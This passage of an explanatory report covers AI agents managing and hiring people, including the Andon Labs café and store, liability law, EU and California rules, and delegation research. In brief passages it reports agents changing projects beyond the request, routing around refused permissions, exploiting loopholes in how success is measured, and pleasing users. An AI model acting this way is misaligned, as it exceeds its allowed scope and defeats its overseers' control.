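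The café's figures are worse in proportion. Within a few weeks it had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its budget, partly on equipment and other one-off costs. Ynet reports that under Mona's first model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café spent a total of $38,000 and took in $9,000. The original budget and this revenue add up to only about $30,000, so here too the lab must have covered the difference.

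Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which focused more on the finances and cut the orders, and later to a newer OpenAI model. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that a visitor in November found an empty display case. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, said Mona had stopped buying pastries and fresh food in the summer because too much of it went to waste. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, which keeps at room temperature. Ali said office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some saying they would not return. Customers who tried to raise the lack of food with Mona on the wall telephone heard the opening hours instead.

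Mona had reduced waste, which is easy to measure from deliveries and sales, to almost nothing. But the till doesn't record customers who leave without buying anything. Ali saw customers whom Mona missed, so a barista's report would have helped the café more than a better forecast. Mona could have asked the staff in a single message each evening what customers had wanted but couldn't buy.

The café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and running the AI model that supervised its two baristas often cost as much as the day's revenue or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

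### Research or publicity?

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the start-up behind it, and admits that his article helps it do so. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers and nothing useful for sale, judging by the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

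Andon Labs gives a different reason. In a passage that Key4biz's *Andon Market* quotes, it says it does not want this future but expects it to arrive anyway, and would rather be the one monitoring every interaction. The lab also has a commercial interest in that future. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, it tells job applicants that it builds "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop". In September, it announced that it was opening up its platform.

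The shop can be both an experiment and an advertisement. Most of its well-known failures are poor advertising for an AI manager, though they help a company that sells ways of controlling one. People outside the lab witnessed some of these failures. The two clinicians described their attempt to buy mugs, the baristas displayed Mona's purchases in public, and a visitor saw the empty case. This evidence would still be valid even if the lab had opened the café purely to attract attention.

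The dismissal is more vulnerable to the charge. The lab asked the leading question, approved the result, announced it as a first and chose which messages to publish. Nothing suggests that the lab invented anything, and it disclosed its own part in the decision, including details that weaken the headline. But it stands to gain from the first dismissal by an AI, so it is badly placed to judge whether its own prompts caused it. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News asked for logs showing which decisions Luna made and which people made. Luna posted examples of its decisions in reply, but a complete log that included every intervention by the lab would be more useful.

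Even with such a log, the evidence would come from two small businesses with the same operator and a handful of employees. The lab changed the models while both were running, so nobody can separate the effect of a new model from that of the season or a new employee. Many customers visit the café mainly to see an AI at work, as Euronews (2026) observed at the opening, and they may forgive mistakes that would ruin an ordinary café. The workers' employer can also absorb the losses and is willing to overrule the manager. A business that had to survive on its own revenue might keep the AI manager but cut the supervision, and neither Luna nor Mona has worked under those conditions.

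## Who is the employer, and who is liable

Andon Labs formally employs the people whom Luna and Mona manage, so an unpaid barista would know whom to sue. Someone who photographs a storefront for an agent on RentAHuman may not know whom to sue if the payment does not arrive. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, owe a debt, be sued or be a party to a contract.

### Who makes the contract

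The worker's contract has to be with someone other than the agent. That could be the operator, the marketplace, or the developer of the model the agent runs on.

Contract law usually treats the agent's operator as the party to the contract. A driver who takes a ticket from a car park machine makes a contract with the company that runs the car park, even though nobody there knows the driver has arrived. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did.

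In law, an agent is someone who can make contracts on behalf of another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent would not count as an agent in this sense.

The comparison is less helpful when an agent promises something its operator did not want. Suppose the operator meant to pay $25 for a photograph and the agent offers $250. A human agent who exceeds instructions can still bind the principal if the principal gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had authority. A court would probably also bind an operator who let software make offers, unless the worker must have realised the price was a mistake. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about fares, rejecting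 the airline's argument that it was not responsible.

RentAHuman's terms make the client liable for the workers' pay, while the marketplace is responsible for its own promises, such as holding the money in escrow. The model's developer usually doesn't know about the bounty and has no contract with the worker.

In practice, the worker's main problem is finding the operator. If an agent has registered without one, an unpaid worker may know only the agent's display name.

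### The JURIST argument

In July 2026 JURIST published a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who had signed up to RentAHuman. It argues that contract and labour law were not written for this arrangement, because the hiring party is not a person. It also argues that the marketplace's description of agents that "hire" and "manage" workers avoids the question of who intended to be legally bound.

The commentary starts from a thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. In a 1986 book, he imagined a company that replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owners. He argued that corporate law would allow this and that outsiders would hardly notice. But his company remains a legal person, so an unpaid worker could still sue it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a worker it hasn't paid has to look for the person or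 company behind it.

The reply that software is its operator's instrument is convincing for contracts. The commentary itself ends by recommending that the law focus on who actually has control, regardless of the paperwork. In most one-off hires, that is the operator, who chose the goal, supplied the money and could have stopped the agent.

The commentary is stronger on crime. In its example, someone tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent divides the task among three workers who don't know they are helping a stalker. It asks one to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and another to report which car is parked outside a house at night.

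Criminal law already covers the person who gave this instruction. Someone who uses unwitting people to commit a crime is guilty of it, even if splitting the work into errands makes the crime harder to detect.

Criminal liability is difficult to assign when the operator meant no harm. Suppose a company tells its agent to collect a debt, and the agent decides to have strangers watch the debtor's home. Many crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness. If the company neither wanted the surveillance nor knew of the risk, perhaps nobody has committed such a crime.

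The commentary goes too far when it extends this worry to civil claims on the grounds that they often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. In a negligence case, it is enough that a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm from letting software send strangers on errands without review, even if the company did not foresee the exact instruction.

Treating an AI agent as a tool can leave a victim worse off than if a human manager had delegated the task. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule applies only when an employee committed the wrong, so if a company replaces its manager with an agent, the victim may have to prove that the company itself was careless. Courts or legislatures could close this gap by treating an agent's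 acts as its operator's own, without giving the agent any legal status.

### A worker is hurt on an errand

Suppose the shop directory's agent pays a worker $25 for the photograph and asks for the whole sign in the frame. The worker steps back into the road to fit it in, and a cyclist hits them. They break a wrist and cannot work for six weeks.

If the worker were the operator's employee, workers' compensation would usually cover the injury without proof of fault. But a single errand, done at a time the worker chose, looks like independent work. JURIST's commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. This is only partly persuasive, since independent photographers also receive exact specifications. Courts disagree even about Uber drivers, who may work for the company every day. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that they were "workers"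 entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled fares, routes and access to the app. According to the commentary, an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026.

The worker could instead sue the operator for negligence. The claim would be strong if the agent had told the worker to stand in the road, but weak if it had only asked for the whole sign. The operator could not avoid liability just because it never read the instruction, since failing to read it might itself be negligent. The worker's own carelessness would probably reduce any damages.

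A claim against the marketplace would be harder, unless the marketplace knew the task was dangerous or a court treated it as the employer. In a claim against the model's developer, the claimant would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the accident. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier by treating software as a product, but as adopted it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An ordinary request for a full-frame picture is unlikely to count as a defect anyway.

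The cyclist may be liable too. If not, the worker may well get nothing, whether an AI agent or a person posted the bounty. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), gig workers injured on the job say they had no compensation, sick pay or income while they recovered.

The ILO, the UN's labour agency, adopted a treaty on 12 June 2026 that only partly addresses this problem. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* requires states to take measures against accidents and to specify what platforms and others must do. It also allows workers to leave a situation that they reasonably believe is seriously dangerous. But it entitles them only to the social security that others with the same employment status receive, so a self-employed photographer gains little in a country that does not insure the self-employed against accidents. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it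 cannot take effect before June 2027 because it enters into force a year after the second ratification.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers work people get through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is the platform's employee. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the platform then has to prove otherwise, and a contract that calls the worker self-employed carries little weight.

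The directive also regulates automated management, including for people who really are self-employed. Platforms must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and may not dismiss anyone by algorithm. They may not read private conversations, track workers off duty or try to predict who will join a union. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* adds that workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them.

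Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reproduces an EUobserver report in which a spokesperson said that most states had not notified the European Commission of any measures. The Commission can take late states to court, but until those states adopt the rules, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

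Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four conditions a service must meet to count as a platform. It must operate at least partly at a distance by electronic means, act at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and use automated systems for monitoring or decisions. Neither the size of the job nor the country where the company is based matters.

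RentAHuman clearly meets the first two conditions. It may well meet the third, because it holds payments and settles disputes as well as displaying advertisements. The fourth is less certain. The marketplace pays workers automatically when a requester does nothing, but the requester's agent chooses among the applicants and judges their photographs. A court could find that the agent, rather than the marketplace, makes the most important automated decisions.

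The directive would not make the directory's operator a platform, because the operator is only a customer. That could change if the operator sold address checks to other businesses and its agent hired people to do them. The directive would not help Mona's baristas in Stockholm either, because the café sells coffee over a counter. They would have to rely on Swedish employment law and the EU's general data-protection rule against significant decisions made solely by automated means.

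### The AI Act's employment rules

The EU's AI Act is broader because it regulates AI systems in any workplace. It classifies certain uses as high-risk and requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for them. *Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the part of the preamble on employment, lists recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. It also mentions access to self-employment, so these rules are not limited to employees.

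CDT's *EU AI Act Explainer Pt 4 AI at Work* (2025) explains that an employer that uses such a system is its "deployer" under the act. The duties therefore fall on the companies that build and use the agent, and the act does not need to treat the agent as an employer.

These rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

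Once they apply, they will probably cover an agent like Mona, which interviews applicants and chooses whom to hire. Having a person approve its choices would not change this, because according to Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if it meaningfully influences who gets a job, even when a person makes the final decision.

An agent that hires someone for one task is a borderline case. In one example, the European Commission treats a system that targets job advertisements at particular people as high-risk, noting that it does more than match people by location or professional qualifications. By the same reasoning, an agent that picks the nearest available photographer might fall outside the high-risk rules, while one that ranks 29 applicants by their reviews and past behaviour might fall within them.

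Classification also depends on what the developer intended the system to do, and the developer of a general-purpose agent may never have intended it to recruit anyone. But an operator who gives such an agent a high-risk purpose can count as the system's provider under the act, and a provider has heavier duties. Those duties would be a considerable burden for an operator who only needed a small task done, such as having one picture taken of a shop.

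### California's "No Robo Bosses" laws

California's legislature passed its first No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, in September 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Employers would also have had to tell people in advance that they were using automated systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, which the National Law Review quotes, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

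He signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer cannot use the system's recommendation if this person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data used. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

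If the law had been in force at the time of the dismissal at Andon Market, Luna's recommendation would have counted as the output of an automated system. The lab could probably have corroborated it, since the employee was late for most shifts. The lab could also have argued that it did not rely primarily on Luna, because its manager had suggested the dismissal. In that case it would not have owed the employee a notice. The law is meant to stop people from approving a machine's decision without thinking, but the lab's leading question created the opposite risk, that Luna would endorse the manager's suggestion.

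SB 947 barely applies to an agent that hires for a single task. It does not regulate hiring, and a bounty ends without a dismissal when the job is done. It also protects only employees. In June the bill still covered contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, according to Mondaq's *Can AI Fire Your Employees?*, but lawmakers later removed the protections for gig workers. A worker on a marketplace would first have to prove that someone employs them. The bill defines an employer broadly, including anyone who controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions "directly or indirectly, or through an agent". This supports the reply to JURIST's commentary, because a company cannot avoid being an employer by having something else give the orders.

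### What the worker has a right to know

A worker has practical reasons to ask whether the requester is an AI. An agent may send them to a street it has never seen or miss an urgent message, and it cannot pay damages. Some people also object to working for an AI, as the painter of Luna's mural did. The worker also needs to know who operates the agent, because that is who they could sue.

The three people in the stalking example could refuse to take part only if they knew what their observations were for, but RentAHuman shows workers only a description of the task.

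| Rule | What the worker must learn about the AI | Must the worker learn the larger purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 (since August 2026) | That they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | No |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | That the employer plans to use such a system at work, or that one helps make decisions about them | No |
| Platform Work Directive | How the platform's automated systems monitor them and make decisions | No |
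| ILO convention (where it is in force) | Before they start, that the platform uses automated systems and how these affect their work | No |
| SB 947 (from July 2027) | After a dismissal or disciplinary decision, that the employer relied primarily on such a system | No |

Article 50 is the most useful of these for a one-off hire, because it does not depend on employment status or on whether the marketplace counts as a platform. It requires developers to design any system that talks directly to people in a way that lets them know they are dealing with an AI. People post most of RentAHuman's tasks and its labels have been unreliable, so a worker there cannot assume that the client is an AI, though a developer might argue that this is obvious on a site that advertises itself to agents. The rule does not require the agent to name its operator.

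A general duty to reveal a task's purpose would go too far, because a company may have good reasons not to tell strangers why it wants a picture of a competitor's shop, and human customers seldom explain themselves either. The case for disclosure is much stronger when a task involves watching or approaching a particular person. Even then, telling the worker would not be enough, because one who needs the money may accept anyway. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent's actions need their own ways to receive notice, complain and obtain a remedy, even though they never dealt with the agent. To protect the person being watched, a marketplace could at least delay publishing such listings until someone has identified the operator and asked what the information is for.

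## How the two directions of delegation compare

Delegating a task to a person raises the question of who employs them, because people earn wages and can be injured, but this question does not arise when a person delegates to an AI agent. Otherwise, both directions involve the same steps: someone decides what to hand over, writes instructions, chooses who will do the work, checks the result, corrects mistakes and takes the blame for failures. Human-to-agent delegation is far more common, so there is more evidence on how people handle these steps when delegating to agents.

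### Deciding what to hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked Mechanical Turk workers about 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a bedtime story. Each respondent rated one task for motivation, difficulty, risk and trust in AI, then chose among four levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation. Respondents most often wanted a person to lead with some help from AI, and no task had full automation as its average preference.

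Trust was the best predictor of these choices. When people imagined doing the task themselves, their belief that AI could do it reliably had a correlation of 0.52 with how much they would delegate. Risk, motivation and confidence in their own ability were not significantly related to how much they would delegate. Respondents apparently relied more on their opinion of the AI than on their opinion of themselves. By contrast, the image classifier in Fügener and colleagues' experiment delegated an image whenever its own score was low, and this worked well.

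AI in 2019 could do few of these tasks, so the survey mostly recorded what people imagined. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, observed what people did when they could act themselves or use an agent. They had 73 undergraduates complete 16 small tasks, such as editing a profile or deleting a user, on a website for managing posts and users. One group had only the ordinary menus and forms. Another could also type requests to an AI assistant, and a third had the same choice but was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

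| Group | People | Seconds per task | Clicks per task | Page changes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and forms only | 23 | 48.2 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Free choice | 25 | 51.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Told to use the assistant | 25 | 46.6 | 5.7 | 1.6 |

The assistant saved clicks but no measurable time. People spent time writing the request, waiting and checking the result, and on a task that takes less than a minute, these steps can take as much time as the agent saves.

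Participants sent the assistant slightly more messages per task when deleting something (0.39) than when updating something (0.25), although the researchers had expected people to use it less for risky actions. The type of action made no significant difference overall. This is weak evidence that people ignore risk, because participants were deleting records from a test site at the researchers' request and had nothing to lose. Counting messages also doesn't separate one confident request from several attempts to explain the same thing.

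The evidence that people differ in how much they delegate is more convincing. Differences between participants accounted for about half of the variation in how often they messaged the assistant, and some people hardly used it even in the group told to rely on it. Lubars and Tan had also found very little agreement about how much of a given task to delegate. An operator has more control over an agent's habits, at least when the agent follows a rule like the classifier's, because changing the threshold changes every later decision.

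Delegating to a human also raises the question of whether they will enjoy the work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 800 people and 21 language models played a manager who assigned projects to either a person or an AI. The manager knew how accurate each would be and how much the person would enjoy the project compared with their other work. On average, the human participants traded one point of accuracy for about 3.5 points of enjoyment. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, they still gave the project to the person when that person preferred it to their other work by more than about 35 points.

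Both people and models gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were higher, but most models changed much more. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did when the stakes were low, but 19 gave it less weight than people did when the stakes were high, and some then always chose the more accurate worker. An AI manager might therefore consider its staff's wishes on minor jobs and ignore them on important ones. However, these were hypothetical choices with the enjoyment stated as a number, whereas Mona would first have to ask the baristas what they like doing.

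### Giving instructions

People often give agents incomplete instructions and add the rest later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to have the user choose between approaches (35%), and 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

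This works because the user and the agent are in the same conversation, and the agent typically works for only about 45 seconds before it stops. A worker standing outside a shop may have to wait hours for an answer, so an agent's instructions to a person need to be better from the start. Even though the simulated customers in τ²-bench answered immediately, GPT-4.1 repaired fewer phones by guiding them than by controlling the phones directly.

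Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem using the aviation term "authority gradient", which means a large gap in rank or expertise. The senior person overestimates what the junior one knows and gives too little detail, and the junior one is reluctant to object. An agent that has just read everything about a shop may leave out details the photographer needs, and a photographer who wants a good review may not ask for them. The problem also exists when people delegate to AI, since models that tend to please their users may carry out a request they should question.

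People can also correct a bad instruction, as the baristas in Stockholm did with Mona's eggs. Agents working for people sometimes misjudge what a request covers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and the agent changed others too.

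### Choosing the delegate

*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a way to choose an AI model for each request, based on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Gu sorts the prompts into 30 types by meaning and calculates, for each type, how often each model wins its comparisons and how often comparisons end in a tie.

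When a new request arrives, the system shows the user its predicted type, which the user can correct. It then picks the model with the highest win rate for that type. If the tie rate is above a set threshold, the system takes precautions, such as asking the user a question or having the second-best model check the work. It also explains its choice and keeps a log.

Suppose that for travel planning, model A won 60% of its comparisons, model B won 50%, and 20% of all comparisons were ties. With a threshold of 15%, the system would give the job to A and could have B check A's work.

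In tests on the Arena data, knowing the type of task helped predict which model would win and how difficult a prompt was. But Gu did not test the system with users, so nobody knows whether it helps them delegate. The tie rate is also a doubtful warning sign. Gu interprets ties as disagreement or ambiguity, but voters can also call a tie when both answers are good, so the system might take extra precautions with easy requests.

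An agent choosing a person for a task has much less evidence to judge by than a person choosing a model. People can test a model on thousands of prompts of every type, and another copy of it will perform about as well. A worker has a few reviews from different jobs and may be tired today. The agent Luna, for example, had little more than a short call with each applicant.

People also choose whom they work for. Nobody answered the AI Village's formal requests for help with cleaning parks. An AI model may refuse a harmful request, but it does not turn down a job because the pay is too low or because it has other plans.

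### Checking the result

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer of its actions individually. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude Code, but now do so by watching it work and stepping in when necessary.

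That is plausible for many users, but interruptions show only which problems people noticed. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues that allowed several answers, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during the work, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little monitoring. A third said they had become less careful over time about requests for permission. Some interviewees blamed deadlines or the number of requests.

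*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. The survey is consistent with this but can't establish it, because it did not measure how many errors people caught before and after months of approving requests.

People who supervise AI agents often have more information than they can read, including every changed file and long accounts of the agent's reasoning. An agent that hires someone for physical work often has only a photograph or a message. It can inspect a photograph at any hour without getting bored, but the photograph shows only the moment and angle the worker chose. If the agent asks for more evidence, the worker has to do more to prove the work was done.

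Workers also have their own interests, and one asked to photograph a storefront may send an old picture. AI systems cheat differently. Tomašev and colleagues point out that these systems can exploit loopholes in how someone measures success. A user who suspects cheating can at least rerun an agent's code, but an agent checking a worker's photograph can't go back to see how the storefront looked the day before.

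### Correcting errors

Having software repeat a job is cheap. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), teams of five AI agents wrote 86 reports on gaming laptops for a total of $47.71, or about 55 cents each. Asking a photographer to go back could cost another $25 and take an afternoon, and it delays everything that depends on the picture. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), where GPT-5 assigned the tasks in a workflow to human or AI workers, work slowed down when it had to wait for a human step. Assigning all the tasks at the start reduced these delays.

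Corrections that are easy to request do not always improve the work. Agachan and colleagues had two kinds of team write about each of 43 laptops. In one, a manager agent could send work back for revision up to twice. In the other, the manager could only comment. Five AI models judged the reports and rated those from the comment-only teams slightly more useful (4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62). The first drafts were about equally good under both managers, but the finished reports from teams whose manager could request revisions had 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could".

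Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves work the manager can verify. Their experiment doesn't show this, because both kinds of team did equally well on the laptops' specifications, the only part with checkable answers. It does suggest that someone unhappy with an agent's report should consider starting again with better instructions instead of repeatedly asking for changes.

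A delegator cannot start over with a person, who remembers the first attempt. That memory can help, since a barista who has explained once that the café has no stove will recognise the next impossible order. But correcting a person also means telling them something they may not want to hear, and Luna instead repeatedly told a late employee not to worry.

People have little trouble telling an agent it is wrong, but the agent may draw the wrong conclusion. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests for permission, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether this route respected the limits they had set. A human assistant would more likely have understood that the interviewee objected to the whole approach.

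### Bearing the blame

There is little evidence on blame. Lubars and Tan asked people whether someone would have to answer for mistakes on each task. People agreed strongly for jury service, with an average of 4.6 out of 5, but across all the tasks their answers were not significantly related to how much they would delegate. The study measured opinions in 2019 and did not test whom people blame when an agent fails.

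When a person delegates to an agent, blame usually falls on that person or the company that made the agent, because the agent cannot pay damages or lose its livelihood. When an agent delegates to a person, the worker can also lose pay, a good rating or a job. At Andon Market, the employee who was late lost their job, while Luna continued to manage the shop.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes diffuse in a chain of delegation unless everyone's role is clear from the start. The worker at the end of the chain is the easiest person to blame and may know the least about the task's purpose.

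### From operator to agent to worker

An agent that hires someone is usually working for someone else, so the task is handed over twice. Suppose the operator of the shop directory hears that a reader travelled to a bookshop and found nothing there. The operator wants to spare other readers the trip and tells the agent to check whether the bookshop is still at its listed address. The agent offers $25 for a photograph of the shop's sign.

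The worker finds the sign still up, but the shelves are empty and a notice on the door gives a new address. The worker photographs the sign as requested. The agent sees that the name and location match the listing, pays the worker and marks the shop as confirmed.

| Stage | What is passed on | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's intention | Readers should find an open shop | – |
| Operator to agent | "Check whether the bookshop still exists at this address" | That the shop has to be open |
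| Agent to worker | "Photograph the whole sign" | The question itself |
| Worker to agent | A sharp picture of the sign | The empty shelves and the notice |
| Agent to operator | "Confirmed" | That the only evidence is a sign |

The next reader will make a wasted trip even though everyone followed their instructions. Only the worker could have known that the shop had moved, and the worker had no reason to think it mattered. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. They warn that small misunderstandings can spread quickly through a long chain if each agent simply passes on what it receives.

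They also suggest that whoever is in the middle of the chain should monitor the next party and send a signed report back up. This would help if the worker had never gone, but in this case the agent could honestly sign a report that the worker had completed the task.

Explaining the purpose of the task would be more useful. In *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a main agent delegated parts of an online research project to other copies of itself. Each copy saw only the main agent's written brief, and the main agent saw only the copy's final report. When a brief contained only the task, the copy tended to search aimlessly or repeat finished work. The researchers therefore required each brief to explain why the task mattered, what was already known, what was still uncertain and what had already failed. Reports had to cite sources so that the main agent could check them.

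In the bookshop example, the agent could have added one sentence: "Readers use this listing to visit the shop, so please tell us if it looks closed or has moved." The worker would then probably have mentioned the notice. The operator could also have looked at the photograph instead of relying on the word "confirmed", although a photograph showing only the sign might not have helped.

### Managing agents and managing people

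Agents now routinely delegate to other agents, but success at this may or may not predict success with people. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models manage other agents on 400 problems, such as finding the cause of a computer failure. The managing model had to divide up the work, create the other agents and combine their results, without using any tools itself. An AI judge consistently rated models higher on dividing and assigning work than on combining the results.

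An agent that hires people would also need to combine results, for example when two photographers disagree about whether a shop is open. But SwarmBench's workers never refused, negotiated, got tired or had a reason to lie, so its scores don't measure how a model deals with such problems.

The best evidence that the skill carries over comes from human managers. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) had 249 people each lead six teams of human followers and six teams of AI agents. The teams solved puzzles where each member had clues the others lacked. Leaders who did well with AI agents also did well with people, with a correlation of 0.81 after adjusting for measurement error. Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams.

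Human and AI teams differed in some ways even in this friendly setting. A leader's positive tone was associated with better results from human teams but not from AI teams. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better than the AI agents at picking out relevant information, and that they sometimes suggested a better way to solve the puzzle. The AI agents stood in for cooperative people in a short puzzle, so the high correlation does not show that someone who runs coding agents well could run a café.

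None of this shows that the skill carries over when the manager is an AI. Agachan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI manager that could only communicate with human teams improved their performance. In their own experiment, a manager agent that could order revisions made AI teams perform slightly worse. The two managers had different powers as well as different workers, so these results don't establish that AI managers are better with people than with agents.

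A direct test would have several AI models manage both human and AI teams on the same tasks, with the same powers, and then compare how the models rank with each kind of team. The human workers would need to be free to turn down jobs and have some reason to overstate what they had done. Otherwise the experiment would leave out much of what makes managing people different.
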